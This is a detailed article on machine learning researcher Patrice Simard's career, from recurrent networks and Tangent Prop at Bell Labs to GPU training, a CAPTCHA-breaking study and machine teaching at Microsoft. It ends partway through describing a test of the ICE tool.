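# Patrice Simard: career and work, from neural networks at Bell Labs to machine teaching

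## Doctoral training and the Bell Labs years

Patrice Simard is a machine learning researcher who worked on neural networks at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s and then spent more than twenty years at Microsoft, where he started the machine teaching group. He grew up in Paris and studied mathematics and physics there, according to the biographical note at the end of *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994). The dates below come from that note, a Microsoft Research podcast interview (2019) and the technology news site GeekWire. Simard mostly gave durations in the interview, so dates marked "about" are counted back from May 2019.

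- 1986: bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, Université de Montréal
- 1991: doctorate in computer science, University of Rochester
- 1991 to about 1999: AT&T Bell Laboratories, later AT&T Labs, in New Jersey
- About 1999: Microsoft Research, where he went on to create a document group
- Mid-2000s: Microsoft's Live Labs, then its advertising group, adCenter
- About 2012: return to Microsoft Research to begin the machine teaching work
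- 2019: move with his team to Microsoft Office
- November 2020: founding of the startup Intelus, with Simard as a co-founder

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a large formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curve. Training a network requires examples with labels, which are the correct answers, such as "this image is a 7" or "this page is a cooking recipe". The network computes an output for an example, and an error function measures how far the output is from the label. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A feature is a measurable property of an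 example that a model uses to produce its output. In the interview, Simard gave the example that a recipe has a list of ingredients. People can supply features by hand or let the network form its own from raw pixels. In both cases the goal is generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set. A perfect score on the training set doesn't guarantee it, just as a curve can pass through four points on a graph and still be badly wrong between them.

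### Recurrent networks: the thesis and the 1994 paper

At Rochester, Simard worked under Dana Ballard on recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves so that earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Under *Patrice Y. Simard*, dblp lists a 1988 conference paper, written with Ballard and Mary Ottaway, on fixed points in such networks. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in once there, and it is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance.

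Simard's thesis, *Learning State Space Dynamics in Recurrent Networks* (1991), describes how feedback adds computing power to a network but makes learning harder. Feedback gives the network internal states that vary over time, and the labels specify its outputs but leave open what it should hold in memory. The usual training method unfolds the network into one copy per time step, all with the same weights, and runs backpropagation through all the copies. Simard added a new energy function, a quantity that training minimises, to adjust the weights and control how stable the fixed points are. He first demonstrated the method on a content-addressable memory, in which each stored pattern is a stable state and a damaged version of the pattern settles into the intact one. Other simulations drew letters in response to an input, or reproduced certain timing effects seen in people whose brain hemispheres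 surgeons had separated. At the end of the thesis he extended the method from stable points to stable paths, and tested it on a network that traces Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two combined oscillations produce.

Stability turned out to have a drawback, which Simard examined in a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Paolo Frasconi. They wanted a recurrent network to store information for as long as necessary, resist noise, and be trainable in reasonable time. They then devised about the smallest task that requires all three. A network receives a sequence of length T and has to sort it into one of two classes. Only the first few inputs carry information about the class and the rest are noise, so the network must remember one bit until the end.

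A single unit can do this. Its state at step t is w · tanh(previous state) + input, where w is the weight on its connection to itself. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two resting states, one positive and one negative, and inputs below a certain size cannot push it from one to the other, however long they go on. The paper calls this latching.

The difficulty lies in the training signal. To learn what should set the bit, gradient descent relies on how a small change in the state at the start would alter the error at the end. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* (1995) later set out this influence explicitly as a product with one factor for every time step. Near a stable resting state, each factor is smaller than 1. If each is 0.9, 0.81 of the signal is left after two steps and about 0.00003 after 100. The weight changes therefore depend mostly on the last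 few steps and hardly at all on the beginning of the sequence. The signal can shrink even faster in real cases. One of the paper's experiments began with a self-connection of 1.25, for which the factor at the resting state works out at about 0.62, and the signal falls below 0.0001 within 20 steps.

A better way of computing the gradient would not solve this, because the property that makes a memory resist noise also makes the gradient vanish. In a robust memory, small disturbances die away, and the gradient measures the effect of small disturbances. If the factors are larger than 1, the gradient survives, but noise also grows at every step until it can push the memory into the wrong state.

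The experimental results were consistent with this. One set used sequences of 20 steps, with 18 runs for each combination of settings, and training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial self-connection weak. In another, the authors held both constant and lengthened the sequence. Success became extremely rare, even though the problem involved only one unit and had a solution that can be written down by hand. They also compared standard backpropagation with five other training methods on this task and two harder ones. Simulated annealing, which tries random moves and gradually becomes more selective in accepting them, did well on all three tasks but needed about ten times as much training. Their own method, which sends discrete error signals backwards, was much faster than annealing and was the only other one to solve the hardest problem, deciding whether a sequence contains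 an odd number of 1s. Every variant of backpropagation got worse as the sequences got longer. The authors called these results very preliminary.

The theorem covers only memories that rest on stable states of this kind, and leaves open the case of chaotic dynamics. It shows that gradient descent becomes less and less efficient at training recurrent networks on long sequences, but not that such training is impossible. Starting with short sequences helps when the problem has a short version. Building in prior knowledge also helps, and the authors thought their results were a strong argument for doing so. Nearly twenty years later, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, cited the paper as the work that details the field's two standard problems, vanishing and exploding gradients.

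### The group at Bell Labs

By then Simard was at Bell Labs, working in a group with Yann LeCun, Vladimir Vapnik, Bengio and Léon Bottou. In an interview with Microsoft Research, he called it "a pretty famous group". LeCun helped develop convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Vapnik was the theorist behind the support vector machine. Bengio and LeCun had just received the Turing Award when Simard gave the interview.

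Simard's account is mostly accurate. The group's formal name in 1994 was the Adaptive Systems Research Department, and its head, according to LeCun's home page, was Larry Jackel. Bengio was a less permanent member than the others. He had spent one postdoctoral year there and by early 1994 was an assistant professor in Montréal who kept a Bell Labs affiliation. The publication list in Bottou's *Convolutional Networks* includes a 1994 comparison of digit classifiers with eleven authors, among them Simard, Jackel, LeCun and Vapnik, so they did collaborate closely. Simard says he stayed eight years. His papers carry a Bell Labs address from 1991 and an AT&T Labs address in 1998, and in 2019 he agreed with his interviewer that he had joined Microsoft twenty years before. These dates are consistent with eight years if AT&T Labs counts as the same job.

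### Tangent Prop

Anyone who builds a digit reader knows that a 3 is still a 3 after a small shift or rotation, but labels convey this only indirectly. This is an example of an invariance, which means that the output should stay the same when the input changes in a way that does not matter. One remedy is to train on shifted and rotated copies of the images as well, an approach that Simard came back to at Microsoft. *Tangent Prop* (1991), by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, describes two drawbacks of this approach. The user must choose how large the distortions should be and how many copies to make, and the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds very little information, which makes backpropagation slow.

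Their alternative works with slopes. A 16-by-16 image is a point in a space of 256 dimensions, one for each pixel. Rotate the image gradually and the point traces a curve through that space. The tangent vector is the direction in which the curve sets out. Computing it takes a few lines of code: smooth the image slightly, rotate it by a tiny angle, subtract the original pixel by pixel and divide by the angle. If the output ought to ignore small rotations, its slope along this vector ought to be zero. Tangent Prop therefore changes the weights so as to minimise

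E + μ · Σ ‖J(x) · t‖²

Here E is the ordinary training error, x is a training image, t is one of its tangent vectors, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. The product J(x) · t is the rate at which the output changes as the transformation begins. The sum runs over all training images and all their tangent vectors, and μ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary error.

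A few tangent vectors can cover many transformations, because small transformations combine by addition. A network with zero slope for horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero slope for diagonal ones. In *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) explain the gain in generalisation using four points on a graph. Specifying the slope of the curve at each point, as well as its height, leaves far fewer wrong curves. Training requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network for each tangent vector, but the trained network runs as fast as any other.

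The evidence for the method was thin, though. In the first of two experiments, Simard and his colleagues trained a small network on between 10 and 320 handwritten digits and tested it on 160 others, using tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical shifts. Tangent Prop did better than plain backpropagation. The second experiment was a toy problem, learning a function of one variable that is flat in three places. Tangent Prop learned it after 1,300 sweeps through its training data, against 8,000 for training on distorted copies. Each sweep also took less computation, so the overall speed-up was about tenfold. The 1991 paper mentions that tests on postal codes were in progress, but the 1998 chapter still relied on the same two experiments and conceded that people had done few others. It also warned that the penalty is a very strong constraint, so a network without enough spare capacity gains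 nothing from it.

### Tangent distance

Tangent distance, from the following year, uses the same vectors and has much better evidence behind it. It is used in a simpler kind of classifier, a nearest-neighbour system, which stores labelled images, called prototypes, and gives each new image the label of the closest one. Its accuracy therefore depends on how distance is measured. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), Simard, Le Cun and Denker give the example of a thick, slanted 9 that, compared pixel by pixel, is closer to a thick, slanted 4 than to a thin, upright 9.

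In principle one could take the full set of images that each of the two can turn into, by rotation, thickening and so on, and measure the gap between the sets. These sets are curved surfaces with no convenient formula, and the search for their closest points easily gets stuck. It would also go too far, because a 6 that turns far enough is a 9. The authors replaced each surface with the flat plane that touches it at the original image. Finding the shortest distance between two planes is a least-squares problem that a computer solves directly:

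D(E, P) = minimum over a and b of ‖(E + L_E · a) − (P + L_P · b)‖²

E and P are the two images, the columns of L_E and L_P are their tangent vectors, and a and b give how far each image moves along them.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose the new image is the point (0,0) with tangent vector (1,0), so it can slide left and right without adding to the distance. The prototypes, kept fixed for simplicity, are A = (3,1) and B = (0,2). By ordinary distance, B is closer, since it is 2 away and A is √10 ≈ 3.16 away. But the new image can slide to (3,0), which is 1 away from A, and it can't get closer than 2 to B, so A is closer by tangent distance.

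For digits, Simard and his colleagues used seven transformations: two shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of stretching and skewing, and a change in line thickness. Allowing for thickness, which was among the most important, cut the error rate on postal digits from 3.3% to 2.6%. Computing tangent distances to about 10,000 prototypes for every new image would have taken too long, so the program first picked the 100 nearest by ordinary distance and computed the tangent distance only for those, with no loss of accuracy.

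The postal digits came from US mail envelopes, 9,709 for training and 2,007 for testing. They are hard enough to read that two members of the group got 2.5% wrong when they labelled the test set by hand. The 1998 chapter adds a second dataset, a mixture of digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

| Method | Error on postal digits (1992) | Error on NIST mixture (1998) |
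|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, ordinary distance | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbour, tangent distance | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 1.7% (small), 1.1% (large) |
| Optimal margin classifier, a support vector method | – | 1.1% |
| Local learning | – | 1.1% |
| Boosted neural networks | – | 0.7% |

The human figure for the NIST mixture comes from a small sample. Between these two tests, in the spring of 1992, NIST ran a competition with 45 algorithms from 26 companies. The training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high-school students, whose writing was so different that tangent distance did much worse on them than on held-out digits from the training set. Tangent distance finished first among the 25 participants who used the official training data. The overall winner had trained on a much larger private collection and so avoided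 the mismatch.

In 1992 Simard and colleagues reported that their method beat every other system they had tried on the same data. By 1998 it shared second place on the NIST mixture with three others, behind the boosted networks. They sensibly explain that knowledge about shifts and rotations helps most when data are scarce, and that a sophisticated learner can pick up some of that knowledge from 60,000 examples. The chapter concludes that, to a first approximation, using tangent vectors is like having a much larger database, and that anyone whose database is already large enough should expect no improvement.

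The flat plane approximates the curved surface well only near the original image. In the 1992 paper, the tangent distance between a digit and a shifted copy of itself stayed very small for shifts of up to about two pixels and then grew. This limit is partly useful for digits because it keeps 6 and 9 apart. Smoothing the images first extends the range, but too much smoothing closes the lower loop of a 5 and makes it look like a 6. Scaling causes a different problem, because both images can shrink towards a single point, where any two digits look alike. Dividing by the size of the images to prevent this reduced the error rate on the postal data to 2.4%.

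The two-pixel example shows another weakness, which is that the formula lets the new image slide any distance. The 1998 remedy ties each image to its starting point with an imaginary spring, so that sliding adds to the measured distance. A loose spring gives tangent distance, and a very stiff one gives ordinary distance. In the example, A remains the closer prototype as long as the spring constant is below 0.5. Simard and his co-authors found that images of real digits rarely slid far, and they recommended keeping the spring as loose as possible.

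### Other work

In these years Simard also applied boosting to neural networks with Harris Drucker and Robert Schapire, training successive networks with extra weight on the examples that earlier ones handled poorly. With LeCun and Barak Pearlmutter, he worked on finding the largest learning rate, or step size, that gradient descent can safely use. dblp also lists him as a co-author of two 1998 papers on DjVu, a format for putting scanned documents on the web. LeCun says DjVu's colour files are five to ten times smaller than the PDF or JPEG versions.

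## Neural networks and senior posts at Microsoft

Simard joined Microsoft Research around 1999 and began by looking for problems to solve in the product groups. He told Microsoft Research that he searched the company address book for everyone with the title "architect", booked one-to-one meetings and asked what needed solving. When two groups wanted more of his time, he told them the best way to get it was to lend him engineers, and they did. He also said that people created 95% of all documents with Microsoft software at the time, yet the company had no document group. When he was told to create one, he objected that he was a machine learning person, but he created it six months later.

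His publications fit this account. The publication index CSAuthors lists three of his papers at the 2003 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition and five at the 2005 conference.

### Elastic distortions and the 2003 paper

Neural networks were out of favour in these years. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt blamed their unpopularity on a belief that training them took "arcane black magic", and offered a recipe simple enough for engineers to copy. It relies on a training set made much larger by distorting the images, and on a convolutional network.

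Some of the distortions were affine (shifts, rotations, scaling and skewing). The new ones were elastic and imitated the small, uncontrolled movements of a writer's hand muscles. To make an elastic distortion, the program gives each pixel random horizontal and vertical displacements between −1 and 1. It smooths these with a Gaussian filter of width σ, so that neighbouring pixels move in similar ways, then rescales them and multiplies them by a strength α. Each pixel in the new image takes its grey level from the point in the original that its displacement leads to. That point usually lies between pixels, so the program blends the four around it. Suppose the upper two have grey levels 3 and 7, the lower two have 5 and 9, and the point lies three-quarters of the way from left to right and halfway between the rows. Blending within each row gives 6 and 8, and the new pixel gets their average,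 7.

A tiny σ scatters the pixels independently, and a very large one shifts the whole image. Values in between bend the digit as if it were drawn on rubber. The best values for 29-by-29 images were σ = 4 and α = 34, although an illustration in the same paper describes σ = 8 as realistic for handwriting and σ = 4 as too variable.

The network has four layers. The first applies five filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, at every second position, which turns the 29-by-29 image into five 13-by-13 maps of simple features such as edges. The second does the same to those maps and produces 50 maps of 5 by 5. A layer of 100 units and a layer of ten outputs, one for each digit, then classify the image. Fewer filters made the results worse, and more did not help. Simard and his colleagues also tried several refinements common at the time, including momentum and weight decay, but dropped them because they brought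 no improvement. They recommended an automatic check that compares the gradients from backpropagation with estimates made by slightly changing each input and weight, because a network with a programming error often still learns fairly well.

They tested the recipe on MNIST, a benchmark with 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. For comparison they trained an ordinary two-layer network with 800 hidden units, in which every unit connects to every pixel. Such a network does not use the layout of the image, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its results.

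| Network | No distortions | Affine | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two layers | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional | – | 0.6% | 0.4% |

As far as Simard and his colleagues knew, 0.4% was the best result anyone had achieved on MNIST. The previous best in their comparison was 0.6%, from a support vector machine trained with affine distortions, a difference of about 20 digits out of 10,000. The other gains in the comparison are more convincing. Distortions more than halved the errors of the fully connected network, and with either kind of distortion the convolutional network made a little over half as many errors as the fully connected one. They gave no figure for the convolutional network without distortions.

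Tangent Prop had taught networks invariances of this kind by penalising the slope of the output along each tangent vector. By 2003, Simard's 1991 objection that distorted copies make training slow was much weaker. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had improved by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about thirtyfold, in eight years, so they could go through the training data hundreds of times. The user still had to choose σ and α, but could do so by trying values on digits held back from training.

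Distorted copies also handle larger changes to the image than the penalty, which controls the output only for very small ones. An elastic distortion makes a larger change, and because it can bend the digit in a great many independent ways, covering them all would take a great many tangent vectors. A distorted copy adds only one training example, whatever the distortion. The penalty is more direct because it specifies the slope, whereas a network trained on copies has to infer the invariance from samples. The 2003 paper lists Tangent Prop among the complications that a good network can do without, but it does not describe trying the method and reports no results for it. The case against Tangent Prop therefore rests on simplicity and on how well the alternative worked.

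### The CAPTCHA study

In 2004 Simard used the same network to look for tasks that machines were still bad at. CAPTCHAs are puzzles, usually distorted text, that websites use to keep out automated programs. Chellapilla and Simard tested six kinds in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*. Because automated attempts cost almost nothing, they thought a good CAPTCHA should let a program through less than once in 10,000 tries. They labelled 2,500 examples of each kind by hand, wrote a custom routine for each to locate the characters, and trained the network to identify them. They did not use dictionaries, although some of the puzzles were English words.

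| CAPTCHA | Characters located | Single character recognised | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, version 2 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, version 1 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.89% |

The figures in the last column are calculated. A Mailblocks puzzle has seven characters, so the chance of recognising them all is 0.959 to the seventh power, or about 75%. Multiplying this by the 88.8% chance of having located them gives 66.2%. Even the lowest figure in the column is nearly 500 times the limit that Chellapilla and Simard had set.

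They concluded that most of the errors came from separating the characters. Their figures support this for four of the six types of puzzle. On the other two, Mailblocks and Register, the program failed more often because it misread at least one character than because it couldn't locate them. The comparison between sites is better evidence. The recognition rate was between 82% and 96% at every site, while the success rate for locating characters ranged from 95% down to 10%, and the two types of puzzle where it was lowest were by far the hardest to break.

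Chellapilla and Simard argued that separating characters is hard because a program has to try many positions in the image and reject everything that isn't a character, a category far too large to sample properly. Even choosing eight characters from 20 candidates allows 125,970 combinations. They therefore designed a CAPTCHA with extra arcs that could pass for parts of letters. MSN Passport, Microsoft's sign-in service, used a similar version for Hotmail registrations. Chellapilla and Simard expected their earlier attacks to fail on their new design, but had no results yet for a program that learned to separate characters by itself. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), a follow-up that Simard co-wrote, compared machines with people on the easier half of the problem, recognizing characters whose positions are already known.

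### Neural networks on graphics processors

Training was still slow. A handwriting recogniser could take three weeks or more, depending on the language. In 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* that special-purpose hardware usually ends in disaster because it is expensive, badly documented and soon obsolete. One of the three had seen or taken part in several such failures. Graphics processors (GPUs), made for video games, were cheap and already in ordinary PCs. Microsoft had applied for a patent on using them for machine learning, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, by the same three, which claims a priority date of 9 December 2003.

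These chips were built to colour in triangles, so the researchers had to express the training of a network as drawing. They stored weights and activations as rectangles of pixels and wrote about twenty short programs, called pixel shaders, that calculate the "colour" of every pixel in parallel. A shader can't pass a running total from one pixel to the next, so adding up the inputs to a unit took several rounds of partial sums. Moving data back from the graphics card was slow, so they kept the weights on the card throughout and sent it training images in batches of 1,000.

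With 1,000 hidden units, an NVIDIA card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. With 200 units, it was only 1.3 times as fast. An ATI card ran trained networks up to 3.4 times as fast but was unsuitable for training them. It stored numbers with 24 bits instead of 32, so rounding erased small weight changes and the error rate roughly doubled. Comparisons with the basic program also somewhat overstate the graphics cards' advantage. Intel's optimised mathematics library made the same Pentium train 2.2 times as fast, which reduces the NVIDIA card's lead to 1.5 times. On the smallest network, the Pentium with this library was faster than the card.

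The 2005 program handled only fully connected networks. In 2006 Simard, Chellapilla and S. Puri extended the work to convolutional networks in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. A convolutional layer applies its filters to thousands of small overlapping patches of its input, which takes complicated, slow code. They copied each patch into a row of one large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication could compute the whole layer. Ordinary processors already had highly tuned routines for matrix multiplication, and this alone made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. A version for graphics processors made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

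Much of this became standard practice. Steinkraus and colleagues predicted that the advantage of graphics processors would grow with each generation, and argued that manufacturers had a strong incentive to make them more general-purpose. Caffe, a later deep learning framework, also turns convolution into matrix multiplication and runs it on graphics processors. According to BAIR's *Caffeinated Convolution*, the 2006 paper explored the same idea independently, so it was an early example of the method but not necessarily its source.

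The 2005 paper names handwriting and printed text as the prime applications and doesn't discuss using the extra speed to train deeper networks. In 2011 Ciresan, Meier and colleagues used graphics processors to do this in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, and found that deep networks did better than shallower ones. Their error on MNIST was 0.35%, barely below Simard's 0.4%, but they also had the best published results on two benchmarks of object recognition, where there was much more room for improvement.

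### Live Labs and adCenter

By then Simard had left document research. He had taken charge of more groups at Microsoft Research, and the company asked him to start Live Labs Research, the research team of a new lab that Gary Flake, later his co-founder at Intelus, was setting up. Flake founded Live Labs in 2005, according to GeekWire (2021), and Microsoft's *Faculty Summit 2006* (2006) describes it as a joint project of Microsoft Research and the internet division MSN.

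Simard then moved to adCenter, the advertising unit, as a group program manager. In 2019 he said of the job, "I am not qualified for that position!" After six months he "sort of fired" himself and became a chief scientist again, and he stayed for three more years. He returned to Microsoft Research in about 2012, which puts the move to adCenter at around 2008.

The two accounts differ on titles. GeekWire calls him chief scientist of Live Labs and credits him with building its research team up to more than 50 people, but leaves out adCenter. In the podcast, he gave no title for his time at Live Labs and mentioned being chief scientist "again" only after his failed spell in management. That suggests he had held the title before, so both accounts may well be right. Titles at Live Labs were also not very formal. The 2006 summit programme lists Max Chickering, later a co-author of his, as a "Mad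 Scientist".

Simard's work on advertising led to a paper on how to predict the effect of a change to an advertising system without spending months trying it out. Past records can mislead. For example, on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, people clicked more often on the second advertisement when the first was strong, but mainly because both did well on searches by people who wanted to buy something. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and seven colleagues, including Simard, dealt with this by adding a little randomness to the live system. For each results page, the system multiplied the reserve, the minimum score an advertisement needs for a prominent position, by a random number that was usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. To estimate the effect of a different setting, they reweighted the pages already recorded. If a page's random number would have been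 twice as likely under the new setting, that page counted twice. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and checked the method on a separate stream of traffic with reserves about 18% lower. The estimates for advertisements shown, clicks and revenue closely matched the results there. The method assumes that users and advertisers don't react to the change, but in the long run they do. Crowding a page with poor advertisements may raise revenue this month but lead people to ignore advertisements later. The paper therefore recommends also tracking stand-ins for satisfaction, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

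### Return to Microsoft Research

Simard returned to Microsoft Research to start the machine teaching group, and rose to distinguished engineer and deputy managing director of the whole organisation. He also set up a rotation programme there that formalised the kind of move he had made himself. Researchers above a certain level could transfer to a product group but could not return for two years. This period covered two annual reviews and gave the lab time to hire a postdoctoral researcher. Simard wanted product groups to gain research talent and researchers to learn what product work is like. He said that researchers at first held on to the promise of a way back "like it's my dear life", but that some no longer wanted it after two years. He gave no figures for how many transferred or returned.

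## Machine teaching: the method, the tools and the tests

Simard got the idea for machine teaching from machine learning conferences, according to Microsoft's feature article *Machine teaching*. Nearly all the papers there were about improving an algorithm's score on a carefully prepared benchmark, and he thought that in real projects the teaching mattered at least as much. When he started the group in about 2012, he chose to put it in Microsoft Research rather than a product division, which he feared would expect results immediately. By 2019 he had no doubt about the work's value. A related group had begun in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and moved to Office. He told Microsoft Research that by following it there he was rejoining people he had already influenced.

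Simard wrote the group's main statement of its ideas in 2017 with Saleema Amershi, Max Chickering, Christopher Meek, Jina Suh, Gonzalo Ramos, Alicia Edelman Pelton, Johan Verwey, Soroush Ghorashi, John Wernsing and Mo Wang. Riham Mansour ran the engineering of Language Understanding, a Microsoft product, based on the same ideas, that works out what a customer wants from a short message. In *Machine Teaching Overview*, Edelman Pelton, Simard and Mansour argued that conventional machine learning could not supply a separate model for every subject, organisation, individual and language.

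### The case for better teachers

Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* that too few people can build machine learning models. They count machine learning experts in the tens of thousands, data scientists in the hundreds of thousands and domain experts, who know a subject well, in the tens of millions. They conclude that most of the models organisations want will never exist as long as building one takes a machine learning expert or a data scientist. They therefore define machine learning research as work that makes the learner better, and machine teaching research as work that makes the teacher more productive. They consider machine teaching unnecessary for problems with plenty of labelled data, such as speech recognition and click prediction. They also accept that an expert who tunes an algorithm for one task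 will always get better performance than a teacher who leaves the settings to the system.

In a typical project, someone writes labelling guidelines, sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling, then brings in an expert to choose an algorithm and has engineers write features. Each round takes weeks. Simard finds this ironic because the guidelines already describe the features labellers should look for, such as a recipe's list of ingredients. The labels omit this knowledge, so the algorithm has to learn it again from thousands of examples.

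Simard wants machine learning to develop as programming did. Early programmers wrote for the machine and cared most about speed. Later languages and tools sacrificed some speed to save the programmer's time. In this comparison a learning algorithm is like a compiler, and the teacher shouldn't need to know which algorithm is running. Simard and his co-authors asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris. All said yes, and they were confident of doing it within a month. Simard and his co-authors also asked a handful of machine learning experts whether they could teach a machine to recognise kitchen utensils as well as they do themselves, and the answers ranged from "yes" to "probably not". They attribute the difference to decomposition, since engineers know how to split Tetris into small modules. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a programmer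 can state the rules of Tetris, but Simard and his co-authors concede in the same paper that teachers do not know what program runs in their heads when they label an example. Someone can recognise a whisk, for instance, without being able to break that judgement into parts.

Xiaojin Zhu, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the term in another sense. The title of his 2015 paper calls machine teaching "an inverse problem to machine learning". Machine learning starts with a training set and produces a model. Zhu starts with a known learner and a known target model, and looks for the best training set to make the learner produce that model. Suppose a learner puts the boundary between "short" and "tall" halfway between the nearest examples of each. A teacher who wants the boundary at 170 cm needs only two examples, 169 cm (short) and 171 cm (tall). In Simard's sense of the term, the target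 is in a person's head, and the problem is how to help that person express it quickly.

### Three requirements

Simard's first requirement is a learning algorithm that finds a function that fits the labelled examples whenever the hypothesis space contains one. Any algorithm that does this will work, so teachers can swap one for another.

He calls the second teaching completeness. A teacher who can tell apart two examples from different classes must be able to give the machine a feature that separates them. The teacher must also be able to combine features and sub-models until the hypothesis space contains the wanted function. Simard and colleagues illustrate this with a class whose members have exactly one of two properties, A and B. Logistic regression compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and no weights on A and B alone give the right answer in all four cases. The teacher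 can first train a sub-model C for "both A and B", which is easy because A + B exceeds 1.5 only when both are present. With C as an extra feature, the score A + B − 2C is 1 when exactly one property is present and 0 otherwise. Completeness guarantees that such a solution exists, but reaching it can require a great many sub-models if the teaching language is weak. If the language accepts any program as a feature, teachers again need the skills of engineers.

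The last requirement is a very large and varied pool of examples. They need no labels, so they are easy to collect. The teacher can search them with text queries or with the models built so far. If the pool lacks an important type of document, the finished model may handle that type badly.

### The teaching loop

Suppose a teacher wants a model that recognises web pages about gardening. The loop in the 2017 paper would run roughly like this:

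1. The teacher searches the pool, labels some pages "gardening" and others "not gardening", and supplies a feature, such as a list of plant names. The system trains a model.
2. The teacher looks for a page outside the training set that the model gets wrong. One turns out to be a visitor page for a botanical garden. The teacher decides that it is about entertainment, labels it "not gardening" and adds it to the training set.
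3. The system retrains. If the model now gets every training example right, the teacher returns to step 2.
4. If an error remains, no function in the hypothesis space fits the examples, so either a label is wrong or a feature is missing. The teacher checks the labels first. Perhaps an earlier botanical garden page still has the label "gardening".
5. If the labels are right, the teacher adds a feature. When a word list is not enough, the teacher builds a sub-model for "botanical garden", with its own labels and features, and feeds its output into the gardening model. The system retrains and the loop continues.

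The sub-model also makes it easier for teachers to change their minds. A teacher who has labelled hundreds of botanical garden pages as gardening, and then decides they don't belong there, has to relabel them all. If those pages have their own sub-concept, the teacher only has to change how it relates to gardening.

Step 2 is the hardest because the pool may hold millions of unlabelled pages. Simard and his co-authors call finding errors efficiently a difficult problem and leave it out of the paper. They also leave out the question of when to stop, except to suggest that the teacher could pause when the time or money runs out.

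The loop adds a feature only when one is needed to fix an error in the training set. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) analysed this rule mathematically in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels*. They counted the labels that would be needed by a perfect teacher, who knows the learner, the target and every possible example. With a linear classifier and d features sufficient for the task, d + 1 labels are always enough. If the teacher must also produce an error before adding each feature, the limit rises to 2(d + 1), provided that no feature is superfluous. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such limit, and one badly chosen feature can make the number of labels grow with the size of the pool of examples.

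The rule therefore adds fairly little effort with a simple learner. But a perfect teacher has no reason to follow it, since it only limits the teacher's options. It is meant for people who choose poor features, or who need to see an error before they can think of a good feature. The analysis does not model such people, and Meek and his co-authors recommended testing the rule in practice.

### PICL and abandoned models

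The group built these ideas into PICL, the Platform for Interactive Concept Learning. It let people without machine learning training build document classifiers, and extractors for details such as addresses, the job history in a CV or the price quotes in an email. In 2019 it worked only on text. Simard described the tool in the interview but gave no test results.

He also wanted teaching tools to prevent what he calls "ML litter". In the story he tells, a team deploys a recipe classifier, finds that it confuses cooking recipes with numerical recipes, and eventually fixes it. Six months later the pages have changed, some features are no longer available and the expert has left for another company. Nobody can reproduce the model or tell whether it still works. If someone removes it, people complain, because other models were using its output as a feature. At an internal Microsoft conference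 in 2016, a panel host asked the audience about their worst nightmare in building models. One woman said hers was that good models at Bing had been lost this way and could no longer be reproduced.

Simard's remedy is version control, which software engineers use to record every change to a program and restore any earlier state. He would save a model's labels, features and schemas (the relations between its concepts) together in such a system, along with everything else that people made on purpose. He sees no need to do this for data that accumulates automatically, such as clicks. A later team could then rebuild the model, provided that its features and training give the same result every time. This would solve only half of the problem he describes, because an exact copy of last year's model will still do badly if the pages have changed. Someone also has to keep testing and teaching it.

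### ICE and word lists

The group had tested an earlier tool, ICE (Interactive Classification and Extraction), on categories that are rare in a large collection. If one web page in 10,000 is a book review and a model needs 1,000 reviews to learn from, random sampling means labelling ten million pages. In ICE, one person searched, labelled and wrote features while the model retrained in the background (Simard, Chickering and colleagues, 2014). The system could scan the scores of 35 million pages, spread over 35 computers, in under a quarter of a second. For text, the teacher's features were mainly dictionaries, lists of related words such as ingredients or months that the model counted together.

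In the test, members of the team each built a classifier for one category of the Open Directory Project, a web catalogue edited by volunteers. They compared these with conventional models that used all 330,398 labelled training pages, with 10,000 words and phrases as features. They measured recall, the share of the category's pages that a model finds, at the setting where 80% of the pages it picks are correct.

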